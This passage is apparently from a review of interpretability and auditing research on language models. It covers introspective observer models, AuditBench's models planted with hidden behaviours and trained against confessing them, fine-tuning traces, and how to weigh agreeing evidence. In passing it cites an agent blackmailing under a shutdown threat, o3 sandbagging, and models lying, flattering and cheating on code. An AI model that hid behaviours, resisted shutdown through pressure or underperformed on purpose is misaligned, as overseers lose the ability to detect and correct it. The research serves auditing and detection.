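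When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so Qwen's accuracy doesn't show that it had learned to observe its own workings. Other results conflict with this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explain their own computations better than other models trained to explain them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that trained explanations follow later changes in a model's behaviour even though the training labels stay fixed. Karvonen's team is unsure why its result differs, but suggests that its more varied task may need more data before models show an advantage in explaining themselves.

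Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they contained confident predictions that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that a model's own explanations help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model family do. The models it tested explained classifications of structured data, which may be easier to explain than odd responses to open-ended prompts.

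*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later extended this approach. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The observer first trains on worked examples. It then trains on harder questions, including counterfactual ones generated with CHIVE's method, and is rewarded for accurate predictions.

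On five new tests, covering problems such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on code, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907. An outside model reading the transcripts scored 0.828 and an activation oracle 0.796. CHIVE's questions probably contributed little to the 0.907, since training on the worked examples alone had produced 0.904. They may have mattered more when the observer reasoned before answering. There, the second stage of training raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the outside model's 0.822.

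The study also trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen, and they scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The study interprets the gap as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both models did much worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so they may have learned the task badly. Several of the tests also cover what the assistant did rather than why, and the one on cheating has only 40 cases.

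### Planting a cause

When researchers don't know what caused a behaviour, they can test explanations by introducing a cause themselves. The simplest way is to plant a hint in a prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer to an exam question, and check whether the hint appears in the explanation when it affected the model's answer. Success on hints may not extend to other causes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

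A more ambitious approach is to train a behaviour into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents describing it. One version in each pair received more effective training against confessing to the behaviour.

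The researchers know which behaviour they trained into each model and what data they used, and they confirmed with tests that each model shows its trained behaviour more than the original Llama does. They don't know which internal features produce it. They also left Llama's existing quirks in place, so an investigator can find a real problem and still be marked wrong. The investigator also has to discover what the behaviour is, which makes the task different from explaining a particular output.

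An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if at least one guess was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
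| many replies with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text, and each uses a second model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave no benefit, partly because it seldom used them well.

Tools that read or change activations helped the agent with some models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but in one model they raised detection of a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 attempts. Having a second model write raw texts for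 that model to continue succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

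δ = mean(h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning).

Adding δ while the model answered ordinary questions produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An agent given these results identified the general topic for 91% of the models after asking at most five questions. Without the results, the best agent identified it for 39% of the models with up to 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its training error by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's position along δ with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted unrelated text better. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

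This helps explain why tools that succeed on planted behaviours failed on CHIVE's claims. When a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In the randomNum case, looking for such a concept doesn't reveal the cause, because the cause is in the prompt and the activations represent it along with many other things.

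Minder's team found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this remedy on small models that showed each planted behaviour about equally often. Adding unrelated data made an activation oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made it more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

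Passing the behaviour on to a new model had a larger effect. When Szablewski and colleagues trained fresh models on the outputs of the first ones, the oracle's average accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) also conclude in *How to train your model organism* that the training method affects what such tests show about a tool. A success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends partly on the method used to plant them, and a tool needs to succeed across several training methods before the rate is much evidence of how it would perform on natural cases.

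### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose two methods both indicate that a shutdown threat caused an agent's blackmail. How much the second adds depends on whether it could have been wrong in the same way as the first. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(both indicate the threat | it is the cause) / P(both indicate the threat | it is not).

Suppose each method identifies the threat as the cause 80% of the time when it is the cause and 20% of the time when it is not, and the starting probability is 50%. If one method identifies the threat, the probability that it is the cause rises to 80%. If a second method agrees and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds become 0.8²/0.2² = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second method always gives the same result as the first, the odds stay at 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1, and the probability stays at 80%.

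Methods that rely on the same data can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the researcher's "harm" direction also contains rudeness, and the imaginary model responds only to rudeness. Adding the direction causes refusals, and removing it stops the model refusing rude, harmful requests, so both experiments wrongly suggest that harm matters. More interventions along the same direction would give the same misleading result. Testing polite harmful requests would expose the mistake, because that experiment doesn't depend on the direction.

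Tools that read activations can pick up information that is also in the transcript. In CHIVE's tests, a judge found descriptions that supported the proposed cause for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Used alone, these descriptions separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions of a model that had read the transcript raised its score by only 0.001. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in developers' system cards have no such comparison, so readers can't tell how much the internal evidence added.

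Comparing methods is more useful when they rest on different assumptions, even if their results disagree. In the investigation of o3's sandbagging, two kinds of edit gave conflicting results, which led the investigators to withdraw part of their conclusion. In the funding-email experiment, the model's ranking of its motives matched the effects of the edits. This match adds some evidence, but the model might have ranked human rights first only because the abuses were the most striking part of the files.

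Two analysts may also agree only because they used the same settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested a method for finding the parts of a model responsible for a task. Mahale applied it to the small model GPT-2 with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work. When two combinations both produced a claim about how the model works, the claims differed 73.2% of the time. Agreement across many reasonable settings would be much better evidence than two matching results from the default ones.

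Incompatible explanations can all pass even a perfect test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks, many different explanations, which place the computation in different parts of the network, meet the same strict causal criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends choosing tests for which the candidate explanations predict different results.

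### Two explanations of one coding mistake

The randomNum investigation shows how to choose such a test. Renaming both parameters nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake, but this edit changed two words at once. The investigator also replaced them separately. The mistake occurred in about 17% of responses with a and min, and 7% with max and offset, so neither word does much without the other. Treating a, b and offset as equally neutral, the interaction is

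(87 − 17) − (7 − 3) = 66 percentage points.

At least two explanations fit these results. Gemma may have learned an association with the exact words "max" and "min" as a pair, or any two names that suggest an upper and a lower limit may lead it to treat the function's results as lying between those limits. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the measured rates.

| Parameter names | Exact words matter | Any names for limits matter | Mistakes |
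|---|---|---|---|
| max, min | high | high | 87% |
| a, b | low | low | 3% |
| a, min | low | low | 17% |
| max, offset | low | low | 7% |
| multiplier, offset | low | low | 10% |
| upper, lower | low | high | 57% |

Only "upper" and "lower" can distinguish the explanations, because they suggest limits without using the original words. Their 57% rate is far above the rates for neutral names, which is strong evidence against the explanation based only on exact words.

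The 57% rate is also below the 87% for "max" and "min". With 30 responses per side, the 95% interval for that 30-point difference runs from about 9 to 52 points, so the original words probably have some additional effect. The investigator concluded that mistakes become more common the more strongly the names suggest limits. This is plausible, but the investigator concluded it after seeing the 57% result, so that result can't also count as a successful prediction. A fair test would have people rate new pairs of names for how strongly they suggest limits, then check whether the rates of mistakes follow the same order.

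Gemma may instead recognise a common type of function, one that returns a random number between two limits, with the parameter names as only part of the evidence for it. The natural-language autoencoder's description, "likely generating a random integer between min and max", fits this explanation as well as it fits the others. An experimenter could test this by keeping "max" and "min" but renaming the function from randomNum to something uninformative. The rate should stay near 87% if the parameter names are enough, and fall if Gemma also relies on the function's name.
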